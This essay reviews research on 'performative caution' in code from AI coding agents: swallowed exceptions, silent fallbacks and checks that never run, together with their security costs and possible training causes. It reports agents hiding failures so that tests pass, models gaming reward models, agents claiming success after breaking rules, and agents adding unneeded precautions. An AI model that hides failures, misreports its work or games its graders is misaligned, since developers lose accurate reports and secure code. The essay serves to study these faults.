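# Performative caution in AI-written code and its security costs

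## What performative caution is and why models might learn it

Performative caution is code that looks protective but guards against nothing that can happen, or that hides a failure instead of handling it. Programmers complain of it mainly in the output of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which use language models to read a project's files, edit them and run commands with little supervision. Typical examples are a check for a missing value where the value is always present, and an error handler that discards the error. Human programmers write such code too, and some of what looks excessive in a small script would be right in aircraft software. The dispute about AI models is over how much the habit harms security and where it comes from, in particular whether the people and programs that score the models' code in training reward it for looking careful.

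The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, made the best-known complaint. He posted on X on 9 October that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". An exception is a program's signal that an operation has failed. Karpathy suspected that the cause was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good results, and asked for "improved rewards in cases of exceptions". In a second post, he showed a function that divides one number by another with far more precautions than the task needs.

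Karpathy later explained that the function was a joke, but it has the same kinds of faults as real AI-written code. In the Hacker News discussion of the post, the commenter criemen noticed that the function checks for division by zero after an earlier check has already rejected every divisor that small, so the later check can never trigger. Another check returns infinity whenever the number being divided is very large, which is wrong when, for example, the divisor is two and the correct answer is half that number.

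### Exceptions, fallbacks and silent failures

When an operation raises an exception, normal execution stops. The exception passes up from the function that failed to the code that called it, and continues upward until some code handles it. If none does, the program crashes, which is a nuisance, but it prints a message naming the failing line, so the programmer knows where to look.

Most languages let a programmer catch exceptions on the way up. In Python the word "try" marks a block of code that may fail, and "except" marks what to do if it does. Here is a function of the kind that programmers complain about, for a shop that keeps its prices in a database:

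```python
def price_of(item):
    try:
        rows = database.query("SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", item)
        return rows[0].price
    except Exception:
        log.warning("Price lookup failed, using 0")
        return 0
```

The line after "try" queries the database for the price, and the next line returns the result to the part of the shop's code that requested it. If the query fails, because the connection has dropped or the programmer has misspelt the table's name, it raises an exception. The "except" line catches exceptions of any kind, the next line writes a note in a log file that perhaps nobody reads, and the function returns 0.

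The function now returns 0 both for a free sample and for a failed lookup, so the code that called it cannot distinguish the two. While the database is down, every item in the shop is priced at 0. If the fault is the misspelt table name, an automatic test that checks only that the shop's front page loads will pass. Without the "try", that test would have failed and exposed the mistake before any customer arrived. A test that compared the price with a known figure would still fail. The handler helps only with tests that check whether the program runs to the end, or whose correct result does not depend on the missing value.

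Programmers call this a swallowed exception, an error that the program catches and then ignores, so the calling code is never notified. The 0 is a fallback, a substitute value or path that the program uses when the intended operation fails. Fallbacks can be much larger than a single number. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, the programmer Sean Goedecke describes asking an agent to group the pages of a wiki by topic with a particular clustering algorithm. Agents given this kind of task usually add a simpler method that takes over if the algorithm fails, such as grouping pages alphabetically. Anyone who then looks at the groups may be judging the simpler method instead of the algorithm. Goedecke finds this worst in prototypes, where the purpose is to learn whether the new idea works.

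Catching an error is often right. A program that copies files off a dying disk should note an unreadable file and go on to the next, because the owner wants even a partial copy and the program can still report which files it lost. By contrast, *raise vibeerror*, an entry on the bad-code website The Daily WTF, describes a piece of AI-written code that checks for a required field. When the field is missing, the code logs this, raises an exception, catches it on the next line and does nothing with it. The raising and catching don't affect what the program does next, so they could only reassure someone reading the code.

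### Where caution belongs

A defensive check is code that tests for a bad value or state before continuing, and its usefulness depends on where it is placed. Checks usually belong at a trust boundary, the point where outside data, which may be hostile, enters code that acts on it. A web form is a trust boundary because anyone can type anything into it. Once the program has checked the form and stored a valid date, checking that date again in ten more functions adds nothing. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), which includes instructions for defensive programming by agents, recommends validating at the boundary or entry point, keeping guards few, and not scattering them. It also says that a check that rejects legitimate input is a new bug.

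Silent failure is most dangerous in code that protects something. Such code fails open if it allows an action when an error occurs, and fails closed if it refuses. For example, a door-entry program fails open if it unlocks the door whenever it cannot reach the staff list. Neither policy is right everywhere (a fire exit ought to fail open), but an error handler written only to keep the program running will tend to fail open.

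Surplus code also does harm that does not depend on any one error. A program's attack surface is the set of all places where an attacker can supply input to it or influence what it does. Each fallback adds another path through the program, and an outsider may be able to trigger some of those paths. The same is true of a compatibility wrapper, a layer of code that a programmer keeps so that old callers, browsers or libraries go on working. In the discussion on frontpage, the programmer Simon Willison objected to over-defensive code because it is harder to review and ends up full of paths that nobody has ever exercised, any of which could behave oddly. A check that can never run gives an attacker nothing directly, but it lengthens the code in which a reviewer must find the check that matters.

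### The training of coding models

Developers build a coding model in stages, and the model could learn performative caution at any of them. It first learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of existing writing and code, so it picks up the habits of the people who wrote that material. Commenters on Karpathy's post pointed to tutorials, answers to interview questions and the work of beginners, who also tend to ignore errors.

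Developers then train the coding model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. They adjust the coding model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. In a 2024 passage that Willison (2024) excerpted, Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check", a stand-in for correctness that measures what looks good to people. He warned that a model trained against it for too long learns to game it.

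In the third stage, a program scores the model's output, usually by running tests if the output is code. In a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy described reinforcement learning from such automatically verifiable rewards as the major new stage of 2025. He explained the method with a mathematics problem in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that October. The model makes hundreds of attempts at the problem. The training program compares each final answer with the correct one, then makes every step of the successful attempts more likely, including any wrong turns that happened to come before a right answer. Karpathy compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw" because the only feedback on a minute's work is one number at the end.

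A grader is anything that scores a model's output in training. It can be a set of tests, a person, a reward model, or an AI judge (a language model that developers ask to score or compare pieces of code). The competing explanations of performative caution differ over what graders reward, except for one that doesn't involve graders.

### A reasonable hedge

The most charitable explanation is that the model lacks information. An agent that has read three files of a project doesn't have the background of a programmer who has worked on it for years and knows that a certain list is never empty, and an unneeded check does less harm than a crash. One commenter on Karpathy's post defended even the absurd division function on these grounds, arguing that such care would be necessary if nothing were known about the numbers in advance and no caller could catch an exception.

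Karpathy's own experience partly fits. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy describes finding the models "way too over-defensive" while building nanochat, a compact and unusual program for training a chatbot. They added try-and-catch statements everywhere and kept pushing the code towards the conventions of commercial software, even though it rested on assumptions that Karpathy knew to be safe. They failed to account for how the project differed from a typical one.

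If missing information were the only cause of performative caution, supplying that information should stop it. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this with 200 pairs of programming tasks built from 50 open-source projects. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one fact, which makes a certain precaution unnecessary in one version. In one pair, the agent must replace an old way of counting bits with a newer method that exists only in Python 3.10 and later. In the first version, the project supports nothing older than 3.10, so a fallback for earlier versions would never run. In the second, a note in the file warns that a separate tool, still built for Python 3.8, uses a copy of the code, so the fallback makes sense. The researchers stated the deciding fact but never told the agent to leave checks out.

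Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted every task three times, for a total of 9,600 runs. An AI judge assessed the runs, and it agreed with human labels in 96.5% of a held-out sample. Agents took the precaution in 48.4% of runs where the deciding fact was absent. They still took it in 24.2% of runs where the fact ruled it out. The rate ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5, which completed more of the tasks than any other Anthropic model in the comparison.

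So information halves the excess, and the hedging account explains that half. But the effect varied widely between tasks. ParanoiaEval covers surplus code, test runs, backups and requests for confirmation, and most of the improvement came where the fact was in the user's instruction, such as a statement of how much testing was wanted. In the tasks closest to performative caution in code, the state of the project shows that a failure cannot occur, for example because a type already excludes the bad value or only one process ever writes to the file. In those tasks the rate fell only from 39.2% to 30.2%. Luo and colleagues caution that agents may notice a fact less readily in a project's files than in an instruction. That would allow a weaker form of the hedging account, in which the guarantee is available to the model but the model fails to use it. Their checks did confirm that an agent would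 come across the fact during the task.

### Tests that fail on crashes and ignore clutter

Another explanation is reinforcement learning on tests, where a crash fails the test and a redundant check carries no penalty. The commenter comex described how this might work in the thread on frontpage, and called it speculation. Sometimes a model writes a program with a bug that raises an exception, but the program still produces the right answer if something swallows the exception. An exception handler then turns a failure into a pass. A fully correct program raises no exceptions on the tests, so the handler makes no difference. Adding one therefore sometimes gains reward and rarely loses any. It can lose reward when a test requires an error, for instance by feeding in a bad date that the program must reject.

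Goedecke also guessed that code with fallbacks is more likely to succeed in training. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested agents that operated business-management software through code. The agents almost always reported success, even when they had broken the company's rules. The authors suggest that training on code, with its plentiful signals about tests and errors, teaches a model to treat a task as complete once the code runs. They inferred this from the agents' behaviour and did not vary the training.

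The account explains swallowed exceptions well and checks that never fire less well. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) show why in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*. They define a silent fork as a moment when an agent can act proportionately or excessively with the same chance of passing the tests. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability π(a) of each action a in proportion to the reward that follows. The adjustment at a given moment is the sum, over all actions, of the gradient of π(a) multiplied by the expected reward. If every action has the same expected reward c, the sum equals c times the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its gradient is 0, and on average training pushes neither towards excessive action nor away from it.

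Their measurements are consistent with the premise. In training runs of a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, over-defensive attempts passed 97.8% of the time and the others 96.5%. Four much stronger models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, behaved excessively in 64.0% to 97.9% of runs when the instruction left open how much checking to do, and nearly all of those runs passed too. The excess was mostly repeated or needlessly broad test runs. At 316 of the 317 forks examined in the small model, neither choice changed the project's files. The study therefore does not measure surplus code, but the same reasoning applies to a check that is in the finished code and never runs, since it cannot change a test result either.

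Tests can therefore teach a model to hide failures, but they only fail to discourage harmless clutter, so the clutter must have another source. It might come from imitation, or from the noise Karpathy described, in which useless steps are reinforced because they happened to accompany a success. Some of it may be a by-product of real robustness. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* instructs agents to harden their code because hidden tests will try inputs beyond the reported example, and a model that learns to handle unusual inputs may also add code to handle impossible ones.

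### Graders who like the look of care

The remaining account of where the clutter comes from is that people, and models trained to predict people's preferences, may give higher marks to code that appears careful. One commenter described Karpathy's example as "coding for the reviewer, not the user" and likened the checks to security theatre. In a stronger version of this account, the model is reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. The weaker version requires only that guarded code scored better and that training made it more common.

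Expert readers sometimes count surplus guards as a merit. *AppForge* (2025), a benchmark in which models write whole Android apps, presents an app by OpenAI's GPT-5 as a case study in good practice. The paper praises the app's checks for missing values and its several layers of fallback as "proactive" and "robust", and notes that all of these went beyond the requirements. This is only one example, and the researchers were not scoring code for training.

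ParanoiaEval provides a larger body of evidence, which counts strongly against the idea that graders like excess caution. Twenty developers with at least five years' experience rated 800 successful runs on a five-point scale. Runs with an unnecessary precaution averaged 2.58, and runs without one averaged 3.85. The developers would have accepted the work unchanged in 38% of the runs with an unnecessary precaution and 78% of the runs without one. But they had information that graders may lack. They could see the fact that made the precaution unnecessary, along with the running time and every change to the files. Someone who compares two isolated functions can't see that fact, and a maintainer who reviews a pull request (a proposed set of code changes that a project's maintainers may merge) may not see it either. In an isolated function, a guard against a missing value looks prudent because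 nothing shows that the value is never missing. A model might add the check because it lacks this information, and a grader might reward the check for the same reason.

### The four links in the claim

The full claim is that graders reward the look of care, that models learn performative caution from them, and that software becomes less secure as a result. It joins four statements, each of which needs its own evidence:

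- AI-written code contains more performative caution than human-written code.
- Graders prefer code that contains it.
- Training on the graders' scores instils it in models.
- It weakens the security of the software.

Any of these statements could be false while the others are true. AI-written code might swallow more errors than human code only because models were trained to pass tests, even if graders never preferred code with error handlers. Graders might prefer guarded code, but training on other signals might outweigh that preference. The link to security depends least on the other statements, because a login check that grants access when it hits an error is equally dangerous no matter who wrote it or why. The distinction between the two halves of the definition also matters most for security. A hidden failure can create a vulnerability by itself, whereas a check that never runs does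 harm only by adding code and taking up reviewers' attention. A count of defensive checks that combines the two could therefore show a large difference between AI and human code without showing any difference in risk.

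## A matched comparison of AI-written and human-written files

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026), short for AI-Induced Risk Audit, tests whether AI-written code hides more failures than human-written code. It uses a program that scans source code for 15 kinds of fault and compares the counts. In the larger of two comparisons, files attributed to AI agents had 1.80 times as many high-severity findings per file as files attributed to people, and the clearest difference was in exception handling. The study doesn't cover the other half of performative caution, checks against things that cannot happen.

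### The hypothesis and the scanner

The idea came from building governance software with AI coding agents. Such software has to fail closed, but the agents kept putting silent exception handlers into the code that handled audit records. Parris explains this with the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis, which holds that evaluators penalize crashes heavily and wrong or degraded results much less. Over many rounds of training, a model would learn to write code that appears correct under the conditions evaluators are likely to try.

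Parris attributes this mainly to human feedback, but also mentions scripts that only have to run to completion in a simple test environment. The explanation therefore covers training on tests as well as on human preferences, so evidence for it would not by itself favour the narrower claim that graders like code that looks careful.

What the resulting code lacks, in Parris's term, is failure truthfulness: the property that a system's observable outputs accurately represent whether it has succeeded or failed internally. This differs from correctness. A program can give the right answer whenever everything works and still report success when something breaks. Two short functions illustrate the difference. Parris labels this one typical of AI (comments removed):

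```python
def process(data):
    try:
        result = persist(data)
        return {"status": "ok"}
    except Exception:
        log.warning("persist_failed")
        return {"status": "ok"}
```

and this one typical of people:

```python
def process(data):
    result = persist(data)
    if not result:
        raise PersistenceError("persist_returned_empty")
    return {"status": "ok"}
```

In both functions, "persist" saves the data and raises an exception if it cannot. The first function catches the exception and returns "ok" whether or not the save succeeded. The second lets the exception reach the caller, and raises its own if "persist" returns an empty result. Parris offers the pair as an illustration and does not trace either function to a real project.

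The scanner works by fixed rules. It breaks a file into its grammatical parts and searches them for set patterns, so it gives the same result every time it reads the same file. Thirteen of the 15 checks run automatically, and two need a person. Several concern hidden failure directly:

- returning success after a critical operation has failed
- swallowing exceptions
- losing audit records without stopping
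- starting up normally after a failed initialisation

Another check looks for fallbacks scattered through the code, and another looks for ambiguous return values, such as an empty result that could mean either "nothing found" or "the search failed". Some checks, like the one for unsupervised background tasks, have less to do with caution. The scanner rates a finding high if it clearly conceals a failure, medium if it creates a risky ambiguity, and low if it is a scattered fallback that might be acceptable.

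Parris first ran the scanner on six private systems from the environment where the idea arose, leaving out a seventh because its developers had already repaired many known errors. The scanner produced 4,120 findings in 1,643 files, including 1,522 high-severity findings. Swallowed or over-broad exceptions were the largest group, with 1,239 findings. One system accounted for 3,487 of the total. The audit cannot test the hypothesis because it has no human-written code for comparison and the same systems had inspired the checks. Parris presents it as a description of the setting.

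### The pilot and the replication

The first comparison was a pilot with 600 files. The 300 AI files came from pull requests in AIDev, a public collection of agents' work, and the 300 human files came from repositories whose last commit was before January 2022. Each group had 100 files each in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript (a version of JavaScript that adds types). The AI files averaged 0.267 high-severity findings and the human files 0.203, a ratio of 1.32.

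The rate of high-severity findings varied by language. In JavaScript, the AI files had 3.18 times as many per file as the human files (0.54 against 0.17). In Python, the rates were nearly equal, at 0.11 for AI files and 0.12 for human files. In TypeScript, the human files had the higher rate (0.32 against 0.15), but one file accounted for 22 of their 32 findings, and without it the human rate fell to 0.10. The human TypeScript files came from only six repositories, so a single outlier was likely to distort the rate.

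The overall ratio also depends on the severity ratings. With medium and low findings included, the human files in the pilot had more findings than the AI files, 279 against 252.

For the replication, Parris rebuilt the human side from files in GitHub pull requests, after filtering out those with signs of AI involvement. The matching procedure paired the two sides by language and file size and took no more than four human files from any repository. It left 955 files on each side, with 415 high-severity findings in the AI files and 231 in the human ones. Per file, the rates were:

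| Language | AI files | Human files | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.86 |
| Python | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.27 |
| TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.42 |
| All | 0.435 | 0.242 | 1.80 |

The results now went in the same direction in all three languages, and this time the AI files also had more findings in total across all severities, 1,196 against 914. That is a ratio of 1.31, so the severity ratings still account for a good part of the 1.80 ratio.

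Parris says the better human sample removed the pilot's ambiguity. That is plausible for TypeScript, but it cannot explain the Python result. The human rate in Python barely changed between the two studies (0.12 and 0.129), while the AI rate rose from 0.11 to 0.293, even though both AI samples came from AIDev. The result evidently depends a good deal on which agent-written files are sampled.

The replication's AI files came from 135 repositories, about seven from each, while its human files came from 279, between three and four from each. A few repositories with unusual habits could therefore have a large effect on the AI result, much as one file did on the human result in the pilot. Parris reports no test for this in the replication and no margin of error for the 1.80 figure.

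### Where the gap lies

The difference was concentrated in one check. In the replication, AI files had 263 failures in exception handling and human files had 185. AI files also relaxed safety in development settings more often, though the counts were small. The other published counts were close or went the other way:

| Check | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowed or over-broad exceptions | 263 | 185 |
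| Safety relaxed in development settings | 23 | 13 |
| Degraded output presented without warning | 43 | 45 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Ambiguous return values | 30 | 32 |
| Unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 |

The exception-handling result is more consistent between the two studies than the overall result. The ratio is 1.42 in both, with counts of 61 and 43 in the pilot, even though the studies used different human files. Parris argues that the uneven results across checks also count against a general bias in the scanner, because a scanner that tended to mark AI code down would have done so on every check. This is a fair point, but it doesn't rule out a bias in the exception check alone.

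But the near-parity on fallbacks and return values doesn't fit the hypothesis well. Returning a substitute value avoids a crash just as well as swallowing an exception does, and Parris names both as behaviour that raters would reward. If raters' preferences shaped the code, fallbacks should also be more common in AI files. The scanner may be poor at finding them, since Parris describes its fallback check as heuristic. Parris accepts that the data don't support a uniform effect and makes a narrower claim centred on exceptions.

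The counts in this table appear to be numbers of files that failed a check. In the private audit, every low-severity finding came from the fallback check, but the AI files in the replication had 65 low-severity findings and only 33 fallback failures, which would make sense if some files had several findings each. If so, about 28% of AI files and 19% of human files had at least one exception-handling fault, and the habit would be more common in AI code but not unusual in human code. The published counts for public code don't include the fault in Parris's own example, returning "ok" after a failed save, so they can't be used to tell whether agents do that more often than people.

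### From a difference to a cause

Parris built the scanner to find the pattern that the hypothesis predicts. That is reasonable, but the scanner's findings then need checking, and Parris reports no sample in which people judged how many were real faults. The scanner could flag a program that deliberately skips an unreadable file and reports it later, as well as one that loses data. The severity ratings also come from the scanner's rules. In the private audit, 11 of the 13 automatic checks produced findings of only one severity. Parris takes this as a sign that each kind of fault has consistent consequences, but a simpler explanation is that the rules assign most checks a single severity.

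The data are also observational. Developers choose which work to give an agent, and Parris matched files by language and size but not by what the code does. Code that calls outside services has far more operations that can fail than code that does arithmetic, so it needs more exception handlers no matter who writes it. If developers give agents more of that work, AI-written files will contain more handlers, and more bad ones, even if agents and humans write handlers the same way.

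AI-written code comes from different agents, and their security results vary. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared pull requests from five agents in the same AIDev collection with human ones, looking for security smells, which are patterns that often indicate a weakness, such as a password written into the code. Among the pull requests whose code Kraishan analysed, 2.9% of the agents' and 4.6% of the human ones contained at least one smell. But the rate was 1.6% for Cursor and 9.5% for Claude Code, whose median pull request changed 495 lines, against 52 for people. Kraishan did not count exception handling, so the agents' lower overall rate does not contradict Parris. However, a pooled figure for AI code can depend on which agents supplied most of it, and Parris gives no breakdown by agent. Kraishan's pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. If Parris's files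 are of similar age, they come from much weaker agents than those of late 2026.

Even if the files were perfectly matched, a difference between them would not identify its cause. A direct test would compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a version of the same model trained on human preferences. If both swallowed exceptions equally often, imitation of human code would be the better explanation. The human files also contain many swallowed exceptions. If the preference-trained version swallowed them more often, that would support the hypothesis. Parris lists this comparison as a next step but has not done it. Separating the influence of human raters from that of tests would require a third model, trained on tests alone.

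### The scanner and an AI evaluator

Parris also tested whether an AI model, MiniMax-M2, would notice these faults when reviewing code. The model examined parts of the largest private system, and Parris reports that the scanner's findings outnumbered the model's by 44 to 1. Parris treats this as exploratory evidence that AI evaluators share the tendency to suppress failure.

The 44-to-1 ratio is a poor guide to how much the model missed. It matches only one of the published comparisons, for a directory of 28 files in which the scanner made 222 findings and the model made five. In the scan of the whole repository, the scanner made 3,297 findings and the model made none, but the model did not receive all the code because the prompt was cut short. On the three files that Parris submitted one at a time, with nothing cut off, the counts were 89 and six, or about 15 to 1.

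Those totals still aren't directly comparable, because the scanner counts every instance of a fault, while the prompt called for one result per check. Counted by check, the scanner reported 22 failures across the three files. The model also marked five of these as failures, all in the same file, and marked the other 17 as passes. Parris had no human verdicts to settle the disagreements and counted each one as suppression by the model, which assumes that the scanner was always right. The comparison covers only one model and three files from one project, so it justifies little more than testing AI reviewers properly.

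### Independent counts of exception faults

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports the same fault in large numbers. The researchers examined 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) with explicit signs of AI authorship, from 6,299 public repositories. They ran standard code checkers on each file before and after the commit to count only the issues the commit had added. The AI-authored commits broke the rule against over-broad exception handling more often than any other rule. The researchers found 41,374 cases, all in Python, which made up 14.9% of the Python issues. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues of all types by hand and found that 85.9% were real.

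In ArchiveBox, a program for saving copies of web pages, Claude Code wrote a block that tries to load a data file and catches and ignores every exception. If the file is damaged, the program continues without the data and shows no message. The block lasted only hours before it was fixed.

The 41,374 cases are not all hidden failures, because an over-broad handler may still report the error it catches. Liu and colleagues also did not count human commits for comparison. About nine in ten of the AI commits introduced no detectable issue, and together the AI commits removed slightly more code smells (faults that make code harder to maintain, including broad handlers) than they added, 439,817 against 432,748. The study therefore shows that over-broad handlers are common in agents' Python code, but not that agents write them more often than people do.

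The best independent evidence for this comparison is *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They identified AI-written code from comments where developers credited a tool, most often ChatGPT. They matched it with code of similar length from the same repository, written before the first sign of AI use there. This controls for the type of project much better than Parris's matching does. The security checker CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines on the AI code and 13.56 on the earlier code, with about the same number of high-risk alerts on each.

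Exception handling made up a larger share of the AI code's alerts, which only partly fits Parris's result. Because the AI code had fewer alerts in total, that share would have to be more than 35% larger than the human code's before AI code had more such alerts per line. Mao and colleagues also group together two nearly opposite categories. In one, a program detects an error but takes no action, which is a swallowed exception. In the other, the code has too little handling, so an exception goes uncaught.

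The main problem reported in *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report*, by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, is also too little handling. The report found gaps in error handling nearly twice as often in AI pull requests as in human ones, but the examples it gives are null checks and guardrails that were left out. Its figure shouldn't be added to Parris's as evidence of excessive caution, because a model could score badly on CodeRabbit's measure by writing too few checks and badly on Parris's by catching too much.

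Developers' own reports also include many cases of too little handling. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) classifies the faults in 230 commits that developers said were fixing AI-written code, 453 exchanges where a chatbot's code had gone wrong, and interviews with 20 people who program with AI. Failure to handle unusual cases came up 44 times, and in the commits the fix was often as small as an added null check. Inadequate error handling or defensive checks, a separate category, came up only 13 times, far less often than wrong algorithms or calls to functions that do not exist. This low count is weak evidence that swallowed exceptions are rare, because developers can report only faults that someone has noticed, and a swallowed exception is unusually hard to notice.

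No comparable count exists for checks that can never fire. To design ParanoiaEval, Luo and colleagues reviewed 18,922 real sessions with coding agents and identified 5,574 stretches in which the agent took precautions that the available evidence had made unnecessary. They had no matching record of human programmers' sessions, and some of the unnecessary precautions were outside the code itself.

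## Studies in which models leave out the checks that matter

Several studies that compare AI-written code with human code report too few checks in the AI-written code, while programmers complain that models write too many. Both can be true, because a program can repeat pointless checks in its internal code and still lack one it needs at a trust boundary. Most of the studies tested models far weaker than those of late 2026, and some used measures that don't distinguish useful checks from useless ones.

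### Small models on Java functions

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, compared four models with human programmers on 230 Java tasks from CoderEval, a benchmark built from functions in real open-source projects. Each model received a description of a function, some surrounding code and the function's opening line, and wrote the rest. The models dated from 2024 and had at most about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the results are better evidence about models of that time than about current ones.

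To measure robustness, the researchers broke the conditions in each function into their smallest true-or-false parts, such as "x > 5". If A is the set of these conditions in the model's version and B the set in the human version, their Relative Robustness Index is

RRI = (|A ∩ B| + α |A \ B|) / |B| − 1

Here |A ∩ B| is the number of conditions the two versions share, and |A \ B| is the number that only the model wrote. The weight α determines how much the extra conditions count, and the researchers set it to 1. A negative index means the model's version is less robust than the human one. Of the generated functions that compiled, 43.1% scored below zero on average, 42.9% scored exactly zero and 14.1% scored above it.

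Li and colleagues then read 400 of the low-scoring functions and sorted their faults into nine kinds. About 90% of the faults were missing conditional checks, most often for null, Java's marker for a missing value. In 70% of the functions, the first fault was on the first line, where programmers usually validate the function's inputs.

The manual reading is better evidence than the index, which compares only how many distinct conditions each version has. With α set to 1, the shared and extra conditions add up to everything in A, so the formula reduces to |A| / |B| − 1. A function that swaps a necessary check for a useless one therefore scores zero, the same as the human version. The human code is also an imperfect standard, because some of its null checks may guard against values that no caller sends. But some omissions certainly mattered, because they made the generated code fail its tests.

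In another experiment, the same researchers got a model to write many more checks, but few of the added ones were the right ones. At places where a check was missing, "if" was among the model's three most likely continuations in 69% of cases. They therefore built a tool that moves "if" to first place whenever it ranks in the top three. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average number of conditions per function rose from 1.97 to 5.40, compared with 2.03 in the human code. Yet the share of the human conditions that the model also wrote rose only from 42% to 50%, and the share of tasks it passed fell from 39.1% to 37.0%. Nearly all the added conditions were absent from the human code. The tool worked better with a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose conditions doubled while its pass rate rose from 45.7% to 47.8%.

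The study found no excess of exception handling in the models' code. The models caught exceptions in 1% to 3% of their functions, compared with about 3% of the human functions. The omissions were also rarer in the larger Qwen model, which scored below zero on 33.9% of its functions, compared with 45.8% for the smaller one.

### Crashes in contest programs

Later work extended the finding to other languages. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examined 86,726 faulty programs that seven models wrote in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of these, 52,669 failed to compile, mostly for reasons unrelated to caution, such as a missing import. The other 34,057 crashed when they ran.

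Reading outside the bounds of a list or a block of memory caused about 60% of the crashes in C++, half of those in C, 46% in Java and 28% in Rust. In one Java example, the program reads the item two places back in a list without checking that it has advanced that far. The researchers conclude that generated code often lacks basic input validation and memory-safety checks.

The data support a weaker conclusion. Every program in the sample had failed, so the percentages describe the causes of failure, not how often AI code lacks a check. The sample included no human-written programs for comparison. The tasks were programming-contest problems, which normally guarantee the format and range of the input, so an out-of-bounds read is more likely to be a mistake in the algorithm than a failure to screen hostile data.

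The sample also left out programs that ran to the end but gave a wrong answer. Programs that swallow their exceptions tend to fail this way, so the study could not have detected swallowed exceptions, which Parris found to be more common in AI files.

Numbers too large for their type caused 44% of the crashes in Rust, but only around 5% in the other languages. Rust programs run in debug mode stop at such an overflow, whereas C, C++ and Java programs usually continue with a wrong number. The C and Java programs may therefore have contained many of the same errors without crashing, and a count of crashes would miss them.

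OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the strongest model in the study, produced the fewest Java programs that crashed. It produced 132, compared with 345 from GPT-4.1-mini and 913 from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Human and AI versions of the same function

A research group based mainly at the University of Naples ran the largest direct comparisons. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) covered about 507,000 functions in Python and Java, and *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) added C, for a total of 787,562. For each human-written function, the group collected versions written from its description by DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20b for C). Every version was meant to do the same job, so the comparison controls for the task, which Parris's matching by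 language and file size could not do.

The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, averaging 6.6 lines against 12.8 in Python and 11.4 against 26.4 in C. Improta and colleagues suggest that the missing code includes error handling, handling of unusual cases and input validation. They inferred this from the length and did not count the missing checks. The AI functions may also be shorter because the models worked from short descriptions, which omit much of what a project needs from a function. In real repositories, where developers had chosen and integrated the code, Mao and colleagues found that AI-written code was similar in structure to matched human code.

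Standard code checkers found different defects in human and AI code. Human code had more tangled control flow and, in Python, far more use of another class's internal parts. AI code had more unused function inputs. In C, the checker found 17,435 of these in the human functions, 22,567 in gpt-oss's, 52,932 in Qwen's and 87,606 in DeepSeek's.

The Java results on exception handling conflict with Parris's. Catching exceptions too broadly was among the five most common defects in the human code, with 9,749 cases, and was not in the top five for any model. But the human functions were longer and came from mature projects, where more operations can fail. DeepSeek's top five did include printing an exception's details to the screen, with about 14,000 cases. Programmers usually do this in a handler that then lets the program continue, so some of these cases may be hidden failures counted in a different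 category.

For security, the researchers used the scanner Semgrep, which searches code for known dangerous patterns. These are some of the weaknesses that differed most:

| Weakness | Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Python | 2,243 | 13,419 | 10,908 | 7,318 |
| Improper check for unusual conditions | Python | 13,157 | 1,539 | 528 | 8,214 |
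| Path traversal | Java | 14 | 2,886 | 3,738 | 4 |
| Sensitive data in logs | Java | 3,736 | 6,915 | 30,031 | 9,271 |
| Passwords or keys written into the code | Java | 784 | 1,737 | 5,199 | 901 |
| Buffer overflow | C | 29,164 | 22,454 | 16,786 | 14,231 |
| Race condition | C | 3,089 | 5,231 | 6,593 | 3,739 |

Command injection and path traversal are failures at a trust boundary. In command injection, outside text becomes part of an operating system command, and in path traversal, an outside file name leads the program to open a file it should not. Code from all three models had more command injection flaws than the human programmers' code, and code from two of the three had far more path traversal flaws.

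The race conditions differ because they can occur even in code that contains a check. For example, a program may check that a file is safe to open, but the file can change before the program uses it, so the check a reader sees may not protect anything.

Human code did worse in other respects. Buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, were most common in human C, which also had the most findings that Semgrep rated as severe (13,565, against 5,941 to 11,491 for the models). The only category in the table that directly names a missing or faulty check was also most common in human code, and made up about half of all security findings in human Python. Cotroneo and colleagues take this as a sign that human programmers often neglect exception handling, although Semgrep gave most of these findings its lowest severity rating. In Python, the OpenAI and DeepSeek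 models had far fewer of these mostly minor findings than the human programmers, but several times as many command injections.

The overall rates also depend on the language. In Java, Semgrep flagged 3.0% of the human-written functions and 6.1% to 19.6% of the models' functions. In Python, it flagged 5.6% of the human-written functions and 5.7% to 8.0% of the models'. In C, it flagged 8.9% of the human-written functions and 6.7% to 9.4% of the models'.

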